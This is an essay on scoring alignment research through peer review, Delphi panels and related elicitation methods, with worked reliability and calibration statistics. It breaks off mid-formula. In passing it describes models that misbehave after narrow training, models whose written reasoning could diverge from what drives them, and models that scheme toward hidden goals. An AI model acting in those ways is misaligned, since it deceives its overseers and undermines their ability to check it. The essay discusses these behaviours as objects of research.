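# Structured expert elicitation for judging the quality of alignment research

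## What is being scored, and what would make a score good?

Structured expert elicitation collects judgements from experts using fixed questions, fixed scales and a fixed rule for combining the answers. It suits decisions that must be made before a measurement is available. Decisions about which alignment research to publish, fund or rely on are usually of this kind.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that runs a fund for such work, also includes avoiding harmful side effects and keeping AI under human oversight in its definition (*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). The underlying worry is that methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones, and that some failures would be irreversible.

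Alignment research varies widely. Some researchers train a model to misbehave on purpose and study what reverses it. Some look inside a neural network for signs that accompany a lie. Others debate whether people could supervise a future system smarter than themselves. Much of this work never reaches a journal. For its third annual review of the field, Arb Research went through the year's posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, as well as the papers.

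### Papers, proposals and agendas

A research output, meaning anything that judges score, can be a finished paper, a proposal for a project, or an agenda.

For a finished paper, the main question is whether it is correct. The reviewer can look for mistakes in the method, the data and, if it is available, the code.

A proposal has no results yet, so reviewers judge whether the project is worth doing. AISI received more than 800 applications in its first funding round and assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. It shortlisted 101, sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board, and funded 60. The five criteria reasonably leave out correctness, since an excellent proposal can still lead to an experiment with a negative result.

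An agenda is a research programme that spans many projects and rests on one view of what would help. The question for an agenda is whether its success would reduce risk. Arb Research gives most of the agendas it lists a "theory of change", a short account of how success would make AI safer. For example, one agenda concerns the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Its theory is that supervisors who read this reasoning can catch a bad intention before it leads to a harmful act, which works only as long as the text reflects what actually drives the model. If stronger models learn to write one thing and do another, every paper in the agenda could be correct and the agenda could still fail to reduce risk. A judge asked for a single overall score may well answer whichever question is easiest.

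### Why the right answer is missing or late

Some alignment results can be checked by experiment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a language model began to misbehave on unrelated questions after further training only on insecure code. Researchers named this emergent misalignment, and follow-up papers reported that a little good data reversed it. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) checked both claims by training an open model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The model became misaligned, then about 40 safe examples realigned it, and at first further bad training no longer misaligned it. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, bad training misaligned the realigned model again.

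A second group revisited another claim from the same literature, that models misaligned on different data share one internal "direction", a common pattern in their activations. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the pattern held among models trained on advice and chat but mostly did not hold for models trained on code. Anyone who scored the original papers in 2025 could check by the summer of 2026 how accurate their scores had been.

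Much alignment research offers no such check. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work is judged by whether a number goes up. In what he calls normal science, researchers argue over interpretation, but experiments and formal proofs constrain the argument. In conceptual research, people reach a view by thinking and arguing, and no later result shows whether they were right. He puts threat models, overall safety strategies and the early proposals for supervising AI through debate in this last group. He thinks humanity has a weak record of evaluating such work, and repeats a complaint by the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that the effective altruism movement had been unable for ten years to decide whether Yudkowsky or another theorist, Paul Christiano, was right.

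Carlsmith counts a piece of work as conceptual if no test of it exists when somebody has to judge it, so the label can stop applying later. As models improved, for example, researchers turned several older arguments about deceptive AI into experiments.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, find the same difficulty inside the experiments. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can verify success and reliably agree, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria. The worst are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers want to know whether a powerful model will act against its designers once it is in use, but nobody can safely release a dangerous system to find out. They therefore measure proxies: behaviour in staged scenarios, signals inside the network, and techniques tried on weaker models. Somebody must then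 judge what these proxies imply about how the powerful model will behave in use. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) acknowledges that its own benchmarks, which cover ten known failures, are only proxies for misalignment in deployment. Choosing what to measure is no easier. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, groups benchmark design with conceptual research, where he sees no verifiable signal of progress.

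Carlsmith is more optimistic. He regards a lot of alignment research as normal science, which people can evaluate about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. The work on emergent misalignment partly supports him, since other teams did find out when the effects appear. But rerunning a financial-advice experiment can't settle how much the effect will matter in a system far more capable than the one tested. Carlsmith's view seems about right for judging papers, but Bowkis and colleagues are closer to right about judging agendas.

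They also point out that papers can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten papers each offer evidence that a new model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal), and all ten assume the same theory of how models behave. A reader who treats them as independent will be far too confident. A judge who scores one paper at a time cannot notice the shared assumption, so adding up the scores of an agenda's papers does not give a score for the agenda.

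The timing of corrections also matters. In most sciences, later work corrects early misjudgements, but a model mistakenly judged safe could be released before the correction comes. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes alignment as an evidence-of-absence problem, because researchers have to show that no unacceptable failure will occur, and no finite set of tests can show that for a general-purpose system. He also coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This is weak evidence, because only one person did the coding and a new paper can't cite a replication that hasn't happened yet.

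Even rerunning a study is an imperfect way to judge its quality. *RECLAIM* (2026) cites an earlier machine learning effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code. In its own tests, the strongest AI agent reproduced 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained model weights, and 12% of those without code. Such failures reflect the agent's skill and the missing materials as well as the quality of the paper. In the social and behavioural sciences, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 49.3% of 164 papers replicated by the usual test of statistical significance. Across 13 definitions of success, the rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. A successful replication would not prove that a paper is good, either. Hullman (2026) notes in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* that a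 result can hold across several datasets because they all share the same flaw.

Scores for proposals are harder to check, since most proposals never become projects. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test of how well AI models judge safety proposals. They used experienced researchers' preferences as the correct answers, although they estimated that other researchers would match those preferences only 77% of the time.

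### Citations, prizes and adoption

Without an answer key, evaluators use existing metrics. Some treat citation counts as a gold standard, according to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), although academics who define research quality tend to do so in terms of rigour, originality and significance rather than citations.

Citations correlate only weakly with expert opinion. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs et al., 2025) found a correlation of 0.193 between reviewers' scores and the logarithm of citations per month across 15,002 accepted papers, mostly in machine learning. At NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, the correlation was between 0.085 and 0.103, depending on the year. A correlation of 0.193 means that the two measures share a little under 4% of their variation. The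 true overlap is probably larger, because a sample of accepted papers leaves out most of the low scores. A weak correlation also doesn't show which of the two measures is at fault. *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026) examined about 3,000 articles and found the links between quality ratings and two citation indicators "moderate at best".

There are more direct reasons to doubt citation counts. Chen and Teplitskiy (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, matched about 13 million pairs of sentences from citing and cited papers and found that citations vary in how faithfully they report the original. Fidelity was lower for older and intellectually distant work, so a raw count includes some citations that misreport the paper. Fame also raises citation counts, so *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) corrects them for the author's earlier reach. In alignment,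 coverage is a further problem because ordinary citation indexes are a poor guide to forum posts.

Prizes are not an independent check on expert judgement, because panels of experts award them, usually to a handful of works that have already attracted notice. They need the same scrutiny as other expert judgements.

Adoption, meaning other researchers' uptake of a problem or method, has a similar weakness. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how well AI agents anticipate what a research community will pursue next, and warns that a close match implies nothing by itself about quality. What people pursue depends partly on what funders pay for, and funders consult the same experts. Any of these measures is adequate for assessing influence, but using them to measure quality also invites gaming. Hullman expects researchers to shift effort towards whatever signal determines their success, and away from work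 that is harder to count, such as better theory.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which a second set of judges would give the same score. Validity is the extent to which the score reflects the quality it is meant to measure.

Reviewers can agree on every paper and still be wrong about most of them. Suppose two reviewers read ten papers, and both pass the same eight and fail the same two. A year later, somebody reruns all ten experiments. Four of the eight passed papers turn out to rest on an artefact, like the answer lengths that misled Rao and colleagues at first, and both failed papers hold up. The reviewers were right about four of the ten papers, and coin tosses would get five on average. Shared training, or a shared liking for a fashionable method, is enough to produce this kind of agreement. Bowkis and colleagues give the historical example of the luminiferous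 aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it, and physicists gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

### Measures of agreement

Two judges' percentage agreement is the percentage of items on which they give the same verdict. It makes judges who nearly always say no look more consistent with each other than they are. If two reviewers each fund 10 of 100 proposals, with 2 in common, they both reject 82 and so agree on 84%. They would have agreed on about 82% if each had picked 10 at random.

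Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Chance agreement here is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. If each reviewer had funded half the proposals, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. Navaie reports a kappa of 0.79 for scoring eight alignment papers against his rubric. This is good evidence that people can apply the rubric consistently, but it is not evidence that a high-scoring paper is right.

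For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from the items and not from the judges or chance:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + judge variance + chance variance)

If differences between proposals contribute a variance of 0.5, differences in the judges' severity contribute 0.2 and everything else contributes 1.3, the ICC is 0.5 / 2.0 = 0.25. Averaging the scores of four judges, drawn afresh for each proposal, divides the last two variances by four and raises the ICC to 0.57.

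Reliability also limits validity. In standard measurement theory, a score's correlation with true quality cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. That limit is 0.50 for the single judge and about 0.76 for the average of four. The actual correlation may be well below the limit, because averaging reduces the judges' separate errors but not the errors they share.

### Measures of accuracy

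Kappa and the ICC need only judges. The accuracy of a forecast needs an outcome too.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For all the forecasts made at one probability, the gap is:

calibration gap = stated probability − share of events that happened

If an expert gives each of 20 results a 70% chance of replicating and 14 replicate, the calibration gap is zero. If only 10 replicate, the gap is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, and the expert was overconfident. Good calibration is not enough, though. Someone who gave each of the 164 social-science papers a 49% chance would have been almost perfectly calibrated but no help in telling good papers from bad.

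The Brier score penalises both faults. It is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a payment or penalty under which forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they actually believe. If an expert believes a claim is 70% likely, reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. If the penalty were the absolute error instead of the squared error, exaggerating would have the lower expected penalty, 0.30 compared with 0.42 for the honest report.

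### Four ways to collect judgements

In peer review, an editor, conference chair or funder sends a paper or proposal to a few experts. Each writes a report and usually gives scores for qualities such as soundness or originality. They work alone at first, and some venues then show reviewers one another's reports and let them revise. The editor or a committee reads the reports, weighs the scores and decides, usually without a formula.

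A Delphi panel answers the same questions at least twice. A facilitator collects the answers anonymously and sends every member a summary, often the median, the spread and the reasons behind unusual answers. Members then answer again without knowing who gave which answer. The result is commonly the median of the last round, or the share of members who agree. The IDEA protocol is similar. Experts estimate alone, discuss, and estimate again in private, and the facilitator averages the final answers.

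In a calibrated survey, experts give probabilities or ranges, such as the chance that an independent team will reproduce a result within two years. They do not see one another's answers. The organisers may include seed questions, whose answers they already know or soon will, and give more weight to experts who do well on them. If three experts say 20%, 30% and 70%, the plain average is 40%. If their weights from the seed questions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the combined answer is 28%.

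In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if a stated event happens. If a contract costs 35 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 50% expects to gain 15 cents by buying it, and buying pushes the price up. Everyone sees the price, which serves as the group's probability. The market needs a resolution criterion, the rule that decides how the contract turned out. Such a rule is easy to write for whether another team reproduces an effect by a given date, but it is hard to see what rule could decide whether an agenda, if it succeeded, would make advanced AI safer.

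## How well does peer review judge alignment papers?

Peer review is the only one of the four methods that alignment researchers already use routinely. Researchers have also studied it the longest, though mostly outside alignment. Their results suggest that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than at agreeing on the best ones.

### Conferences, workshops and forums

Many alignment papers, especially experimental ones, go to large machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Authors submit by a deadline, a few reviewers score each paper, the authors reply, and an area chair (a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers) recommends a decision. Conferences can handle thousands of papers at once by drawing reviewers from the authors who submit, but this also means that a paper on the decision theory of self-modifying agents may go to reviewers who have never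 read any decision theory.

The founders of the Alignment Journal think existing peer review serves alignment research badly. In plans published before the journal's launch, they describe conference reviewers as rushed and weakly motivated, and conferences as too focused on short-term capability gains. They find workshops more open to alignment work but weak as a filter, and traditional journals slow and often unfamiliar with the field's problems. They offer no measurements, and they were arguing for a competing venue. Still, their point about expertise is plausible for theoretical work, where few people can both check a proof and see why it matters.

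A lot of alignment research gets its only review on LessWrong, a discussion site, and the connected Alignment Forum. Readers vote posts up or down, and the total is the post's karma. Votes from users with more karma count for more, and a post on both sites has a second score from Forum members' votes. For example, the user evhub (2025) adapted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* from a document for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, and the post received 416 karma on LessWrong, 137 on the Forum and 100 comments.

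Karma is quick and costs almost nothing, but voters have no criteria to apply, so one may reward a sound argument and another a conclusion they already held. Voters can also see the running total, which encourages herding, and even a good post can't score highly if few people open it. The journal's founders make a similar complaint about online review in general, that a few popular pieces get deep scrutiny while most of the rest get little expert attention.

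LessWrong's annual review makes up for some of this. Each December, users nominate posts from the previous calendar year that they still value, review them and vote on them again, and the site publishes a ranking. By then other researchers may have used an idea or failed to reproduce it, so voters have evidence that reviewers lacked at publication. The site also links posts to a prediction market on whether they will finish in the top fifty, and the market for evhub's post stood at 25%. But the annual review mostly covers posts that people remember, and voters don't have to rerun any experiments.

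### The Alignment Journal

*The Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026), a post dated 22 October, announced that the journal was open for submissions. The journal is therefore too new to have a record to assess, but its rules show how some alignment researchers would design peer review from scratch.

Eight senior editors have authority over scholarly decisions, and they usually recruit an action editor to run the review of a paper. The Alignment Journal accepts papers mainly on three criteria:

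- **Correctness.** The claims must be "worthy of belief". Proofs must hold, methods must be rigorous, and authors must give serious caveats a prominent place, such as the abstract. Results that are difficult to reproduce inspire less confidence.
- **Insight.** The paper must advance a principled understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score does not generally count as insight.
- **Value.** For at least some alignment researchers, the paper should be the most valuable thing to read now.

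Of these criteria, correctness comes closest to something a reviewer can check. Value is a demanding criterion, and judgments of it depend on the reader. Two honest reviewers who work on different agendas could agree that a proof is right and still disagree about whether anyone should spend a day on it. None of the criteria covers whether the work would make advanced AI safer. When the founders first announced the Alignment Journal, they warned against being too certain of anyone's ability to assess a paper's long-term effect on the world. That caution seems sensible for a journal, but it leaves open the main question about a research agenda, which is whether it would make advanced AI safer.

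The scope also leaves out much of what alignment researchers produce. Editors decline the following without review:

- benchmark and dataset papers
- tests of what models can do, or tend to do, that bring no theoretical or conceptual advance
- interpretability papers that report what the authors found inside a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish
- training techniques that rest mainly on performance, and attacks and defences that ignore theory
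- surveys without deep synthesis, and agenda or position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution

For now they are also unlikely to review work on governance, the social effects of AI, human–AI interaction or security engineering. They welcome rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier systems, but they want claims that would still matter if any particular model or dataset were deleted.

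Replications are a borderline case. The editors want more negative results, including refutations of published findings, but a reader who asked about replications of empirical work was told that the journal did not yet plan to support them. Rao and colleagues' study of realigned models might qualify as a refutation, or it might seem too specific to one model. The journal does not seem to accept replications that simply confirm an earlier result, although these would help show how good the original reviewers' judgement was.

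The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers, with a bonus for early reports. Before launch, its organisers suggested paying $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with another $100 for each week before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing a public summary. Under that schedule, a standard review of a 20-page paper, submitted a week early, would earn $600. An excellent review of the same paper, submitted two weeks early with the summary, would earn $1,500. These amounts were a starting point for experiment, and the organisers said they would change or drop the scheme if it had perverse effects.

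Under this schedule, payment depends on the paper's length, the reviewer's speed and how good the review looks to the editor, and possibly to the authors and other reviewers. The schedule doesn't reward reviewers for being right. The organisers also mention dividing a pot of money according to what reviewers think of one another's reports. That might encourage careful work, but it might equally encourage reviewers to write what their colleagues expect to read, which would increase agreement without improving accuracy.

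For each accepted paper, one reviewer also writes a public summary of its contribution, its weaknesses and who would benefit from reading it. The organisers argue that a bare accept-or-reject decision wastes most of the expert effort behind it. They had already tried such summaries for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 ILIAD-series conference on mathematical alignment research. In his summary of a decision-theory paper, Daniel Herrmann warns that its theorems rely on strong assumptions and that its framework fits some decision theories better than others. Another reviewer, Rif Saurous, points out that a paper modelling the emergence of general abilities does not explain why they appear suddenly above a certain size.

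A reader learns far more from such comments than from an average score of 6.5, but the summaries are incomplete evidence of quality. Rejected papers don't get one. Authors may withdraw a paper if they cannot accept the summary's wording, so they have some influence over what is published. The instructions for ODYSSEY also told reviewers to avoid an overall verdict, and the organisers suspect that average ratings imply more precision than peer review can deliver. They may be right, but without scores or repeated decisions nobody will be able to measure how reliable the journal's reviewers are.

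Manuscripts under review appear on the journal's home page, where any researcher can volunteer to review them. SciPost Physics already does something similar. Volunteers will probably read a paper closely, but they may include the authors' friends and rivals. The organisers think the resulting bias is no worse than when authors suggest reviewers. Editors assess volunteers on their expertise and typically plan to invite at most one reviewer whom the authors suggested.

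ODYSSEY also served as a trial of reviewer payments. The organisers offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 more for the summary. Papers averaged 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, so with the summary, reviewing cost about $850 per paper. First reports came in promptly, but reviewers were slow to respond after the conference, and the organisers could not tell how much of the early speed came from the conference deadline. They had worried about quarrels between authors and reviewers over the summaries, but saw very few. When they described the trial, they had not yet issued the payments or surveyed the reviewers, and they reported no comparison with unpaid reviewing. The trial is decent evidence that the arrangement is workable, but it provides almost no evidence about whether payment improves reviews.

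### Scores with ranges

The Unjournal keeps numerical scores but asks evaluators how sure they are. It commissions experts to evaluate research that is already public, then publishes their reports and ratings with a manager's summary and the authors' response. According to its *Research candidates for evaluation*, its subjects include economics, quantitative social science, forecasting and AI governance, so technical alignment papers mostly fall outside its scope. It pays less than the Alignment Journal's proposed rates. According to its *For prospective evaluators*, it offers $200 to $400 for a prompt and complete evaluation and commits to an average of $450 including prizes.

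Evaluators rate a paper on a percentile scale against other serious research in the same area they have come across in recent years. A rating of 70 means the paper is better than about 70% of that work. They rate the paper overall and on separate qualities, such as its methods and the strength of the evidence for its claims. For each rating, they also give a 90% credible interval, a range they are 90% sure contains the right value.

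The percentile scale reduces the problem that one reviewer's 6 out of 10 is another's 8, but it cannot remove it completely, since evaluators have read different papers. The intervals show how seriously to take a disagreement. If one evaluator rates a paper at 55, with a range of 35 to 75, and another rates it at 80, with a range of 60 to 95, the ranges overlap from 60 to 75, so the evaluators' stated uncertainty could account for the gap. If the ranges were 50 to 60 and 75 to 85, at least one evaluator would be wrong or overconfident.

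Evaluators also say what tier of journal the paper deserves and predict what tier will publish it. Anyone can check the prediction once the paper appears. The check tests how well evaluators predict other reviewers' judgments, which is a different skill from recognising good research, but it gives them more feedback than most reviewers get.

### How often two committees agree

NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two independent committees and compared their decisions. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random for review by both committees. Of the 166 papers that received two decisions, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%.

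The disagreement rate was only 26% partly because both committees rejected most submissions. The committees made 87 acceptances in total, and in 43 of those cases the other committee rejected the paper. About half of the accepted papers would therefore have changed if the conference had run its review again. Committees that accepted the same number of papers at random would have disagreed on about 39% of submissions, and about three quarters of the acceptances would have changed. The committees' agreement was clearly better than chance but far from consistent (kappa = 0.33).

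In 2021 the organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers (a kappa of about 0.35), and a different committee would again have changed about half of the accepted papers. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014, so the growth had not made decisions noticeably less consistent.

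Beygelzimer and colleagues also concluded that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. A rough calculation illustrates this, assuming that each committee's underlying scores follow a bell curve and that the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.53. If each committee accepts about the top quarter of papers, half of its choices will match the other's, as happened at NeurIPS. That share rises to about two thirds if each accepts the top half, and falls to about a quarter if each accepts only the top 5%. The overlap shrinks because the differences between the very best papers are small, while the noise in the scores is just as large.

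The Alignment Journal's organisers have considered a modest bar for acceptance, with awards for outstanding papers. Acceptance decisions would then be fairly stable, but most of the prestige would come from the awards, which would be the hardest decisions to reproduce. The editors could make the awards more consistent by having more people read the candidates, but the organisers already worry about the burden on editors.

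Consistent decisions can still be bad ones, so Cortes and Lawrence revisited the 2014 papers in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They estimate that half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. Among accepted papers, they found no correlation between scores and later citations. Among the rejected papers they could trace to a later publication, those with higher scores were cited more. They concluded that reviewers had identified poor papers well but had struggled to identify good ones.

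That conclusion is a little stronger than the data allow. Citations are a weak measure of quality, and Hoepner and colleagues did find a weak correlation in a much larger sample of accepted papers. The basic asymmetry is still plausible, because a fatal mistake in a proof is enough for most reviewers to reject a paper, while no single feature makes everyone regard one as excellent.

Other fields have similar levels of agreement. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 70 measurements of reviewer agreement from 48 studies, which covered 19,443 manuscripts. The average agreement between individual reviewers was 0.34 in studies that used an intraclass correlation or a similar measure, and 0.17 in those that used Cohen's kappa. Larger studies tended to find less agreement, so 0.34 may be too high. At NeurIPS, the kappa between whole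 committees was roughly double the average kappa between two individual reviewers, as one would hope, since each committee drew on several reviewers and an area chair.

*How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions and Peer-review Decisions?* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022), a survey of authors at NeurIPS 2021, suggests that some of this disagreement is not error. Authors who had submitted several papers ranked them by scientific contribution, and their rankings conflicted with the conference's decisions about a third of the time. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed with one another about as often. They knew the papers as well as anyone could, so they presumably disagreed because they valued different things, which a more careful reading would not have changed. Cortes and Lawrence likewise warn against trying to remove the subjective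 element from review altogether.

Neither NeurIPS experiment gives separate figures for alignment papers. Agreement could be lower for conceptual alignment work, which has few shared standards. It could also be higher, because many of the reviewers know one another and have read the same forum posts, but then it would be weaker evidence that their judgments were right. The experiments also predate the widespread use of language models in reviewing. ICML 2026 let authors and reviewers choose between a policy that bans these models and one that allows them for limited purposes. A large randomised experiment at ICLR in 2025 tested whether automated feedback improved reviews, rather than whether a second set of reviewers would reach the same decision.

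### What extra reviewers buy

If single reviewers are unreliable, the simplest remedy is to ask more of them. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average score of k reviewers:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single reviewer, and the formula follows from the intraclass correlation. If the total variance of a single score is set to 1, differences between papers account for r of it, and averaging k scores shrinks the remaining 1 − r to (1 − r) / k. The reliability of the average is therefore r / (r + (1 − r) / k), and multiplying the top and bottom by k gives the formula.

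The results below use r = 0.34, the average from Bornmann and colleagues, and a cost of $300 per review, the average at ODYSSEY.

| Reviewers | Reliability of the average | Highest possible correlation with true quality | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.58 | $300 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.71 | $600 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.78 | $900 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.85 | $1,500 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.90 | $2,400 |
| 12 | 0.86 | 0.93 | $3,600 |

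Adding a second and third reviewer improves reliability the most. Eight reviewers are needed to pass 0.8, a common threshold for a dependable measurement, and few venues could find eight qualified people for every paper. The correlation of 0.53 that fits the NeurIPS results is between the formula's figures for two and three reviewers, so the formula seems roughly right for conferences.

The Alignment Journal is relying on better reviewers rather than more of them. In its first weeks, each paper on its home page had places for two or three reviewers. For three reviewers to be as reliable as eight average ones, the reliability of a single reviewer would have to rise from 0.34 to about 0.58, and for two it would have to reach 0.67. That would be a large improvement to get from payment and careful matching, and the journal has published no data on whether they achieve it. The supply of experts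 is a bigger obstacle than money. The organisers consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable, which would pay for ten reviews at ODYSSEY's average price.

All of this assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. If reviewers read one another's reports before scoring, their errors will start to match, and averaging their scores will remove less of the error. Errors that reviewers share from the outset do more damage. Suppose that 0.10 of the 0.34 reflects a shared liking for a fashionable method, unrelated to quality, and only 0.24 reflects quality. The average score of three reviewers would then have a correlation of 0.65 with quality, and that of eight reviewers 0.75. No number of reviewers could raise it above 0.84. In a field whose experts all trained in the same few places, extra reviewers would help little unless some came from outside. The Alignment Journal intends to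 recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, which may help more than adding another specialist would.

### Review as a way of improving papers

Defenders of peer review often reply that the accept-or-reject decision is its least important result. They argue that reviewers find mistakes, ask for missing evidence and make authors tone down their claims, which improves the paper even if luck decides where it appears.

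The evidence on how well peer review works comes mainly from medicine. In *Manuscript Quality before and after Peer Review and Editing at Annals of Internal Medicine*, Goodman, Berlin and colleagues (1994) had experts rate the submitted and published versions of 111 papers, without knowing which version they had. Ratings improved on 33 of 34 features, and the share of features rated acceptable rose by about seven percentage points from 75%. The discussion of a study's limitations was among the features that improved most. The overall gain was modest, and the study cannot separate the reviewers' contribution from the editors'. It also covered only papers that the journal accepted.

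However, reviewers miss most errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent papers with deliberate mistakes to about 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors. Training made only a small difference.

A second and third reviewer help more with finding errors than with scoring, because only one reviewer has to notice a mistake. If each reviewer has a 29% chance of catching a given error (2.6 out of nine) and they search independently, the chance that at least one of three catches it is 1 − 0.71³, or about 64%. The true figure is probably lower, since reviewers tend to catch the same obvious errors. It will be higher if an editor chooses reviewers with different skills, such as a statistician and a specialist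 in the method. Those two may well disagree about the paper's overall score, but an editor who cares mainly about errors should accept that, even though it makes the venue look less reliable.

Authors give mixed accounts of peer review. A commenter on the forum post *The case for a journal of AI alignment* had published several physics papers and remembered only one useful piece of feedback, which pointed out a typo in an equation. The rest of the feedback was about whether the paper deserved to be published. In the survey by Rastogi and colleagues, at least 30% of authors said their opinion of their own paper had improved after review, whether it was accepted or rejected. This is only weak evidence that the papers themselves got better.

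In alignment, corrections may also come too late to reach many readers. The Alignment Journal requires authors to post a preprint, so other researchers may already be building on a paper before reviewers read it. The founders hope eventually to cut the time from submission to publication to about a month, which would help. Even then, reviewers will miss some errors, because only a new experiment can expose them.

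## How does a Delphi panel work, and does discussion improve its answers?

When experts see one another's answers, they may correct one another's mistakes, but they may also start to make the same mistakes. Delphi panels and the IDEA protocol try to keep the corrections and limit the shared mistakes by controlling what experts learn about one another's views and when. Experiments suggest that this usually makes estimates more accurate, although most of the experiments used questions with known answers, such as the height of a building.

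### A Delphi panel, round by round

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed Delphi for military planning. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial. Over five questionnaires, seven experts took the part of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount. The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. By the end, the highest was a little over twice the lowest, but nobody ever found out whether the panel was right.

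A few years later, Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, described a version with four questionnaires. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Each expert answers alone. The facilitator works out the median and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers.
2. Everyone sees these figures and answers again. Experts whose answers lie outside the range either change them or give reasons for them.
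3. Everyone sees the reasons, without names, and can criticise them while revising.
4. Everyone sees the criticisms and gives a final answer. The median of these answers is the panel's result.

Anonymity is meant to stop a famous or forceful member from swaying the rest. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) mentions individual estimates, summary statistics and arguments as forms the feedback can take. The choice matters because experts can see from a median that others disagree with them, but they need arguments to see why.

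The facilitator also needs a rule for when to stop. Many panels fix the number of rounds in advance. Others stop when enough members agree, which is risky because answers tend to converge anyway. Dalkey (1968) reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that in most cases the spread of answers narrowed with each round, so a facilitator who keeps going will usually get agreement even if nobody has learnt anything. It is safer to stop when answers no longer change. A panel can then end with two groups that still disagree, which is useful to know about an agenda whose supporters and critics hold different theories of what would help.

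### What the IDEA protocol changes

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") grew out of biosecurity work for the Australian government, and its developers later tested it in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Unlike members of a classic Delphi panel, the experts talk to one another, but the facilitator does not ask them to agree.

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018), in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, recommend 10 to 20 experts with varied backgrounds, because age, publications and reputation poorly predict who will judge well. Two outside specialists check the questions for ambiguity. The organisers withhold background data until the discussion, because experts tend to anchor on the first number they see. Before the discussion, the experts may consult anyone except one another.

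To elicit a probability, the facilitator uses a three-step question that asks for the lowest plausible probability, the highest, and then a best guess. Asking for the extremes first makes experts consider evidence against their own view before they settle on a number. The word "plausible" discourages them from answering "between 0% and 100%", which is always correct but uninformative.

Quantities call for a four-step question, which also asks how confident the expert is that the true value lies between the two bounds. The facilitator then rescales everyone's range to the same level of confidence, often 80%:

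new lower bound = best guess − (best guess − lower bound) × (80% / stated confidence)

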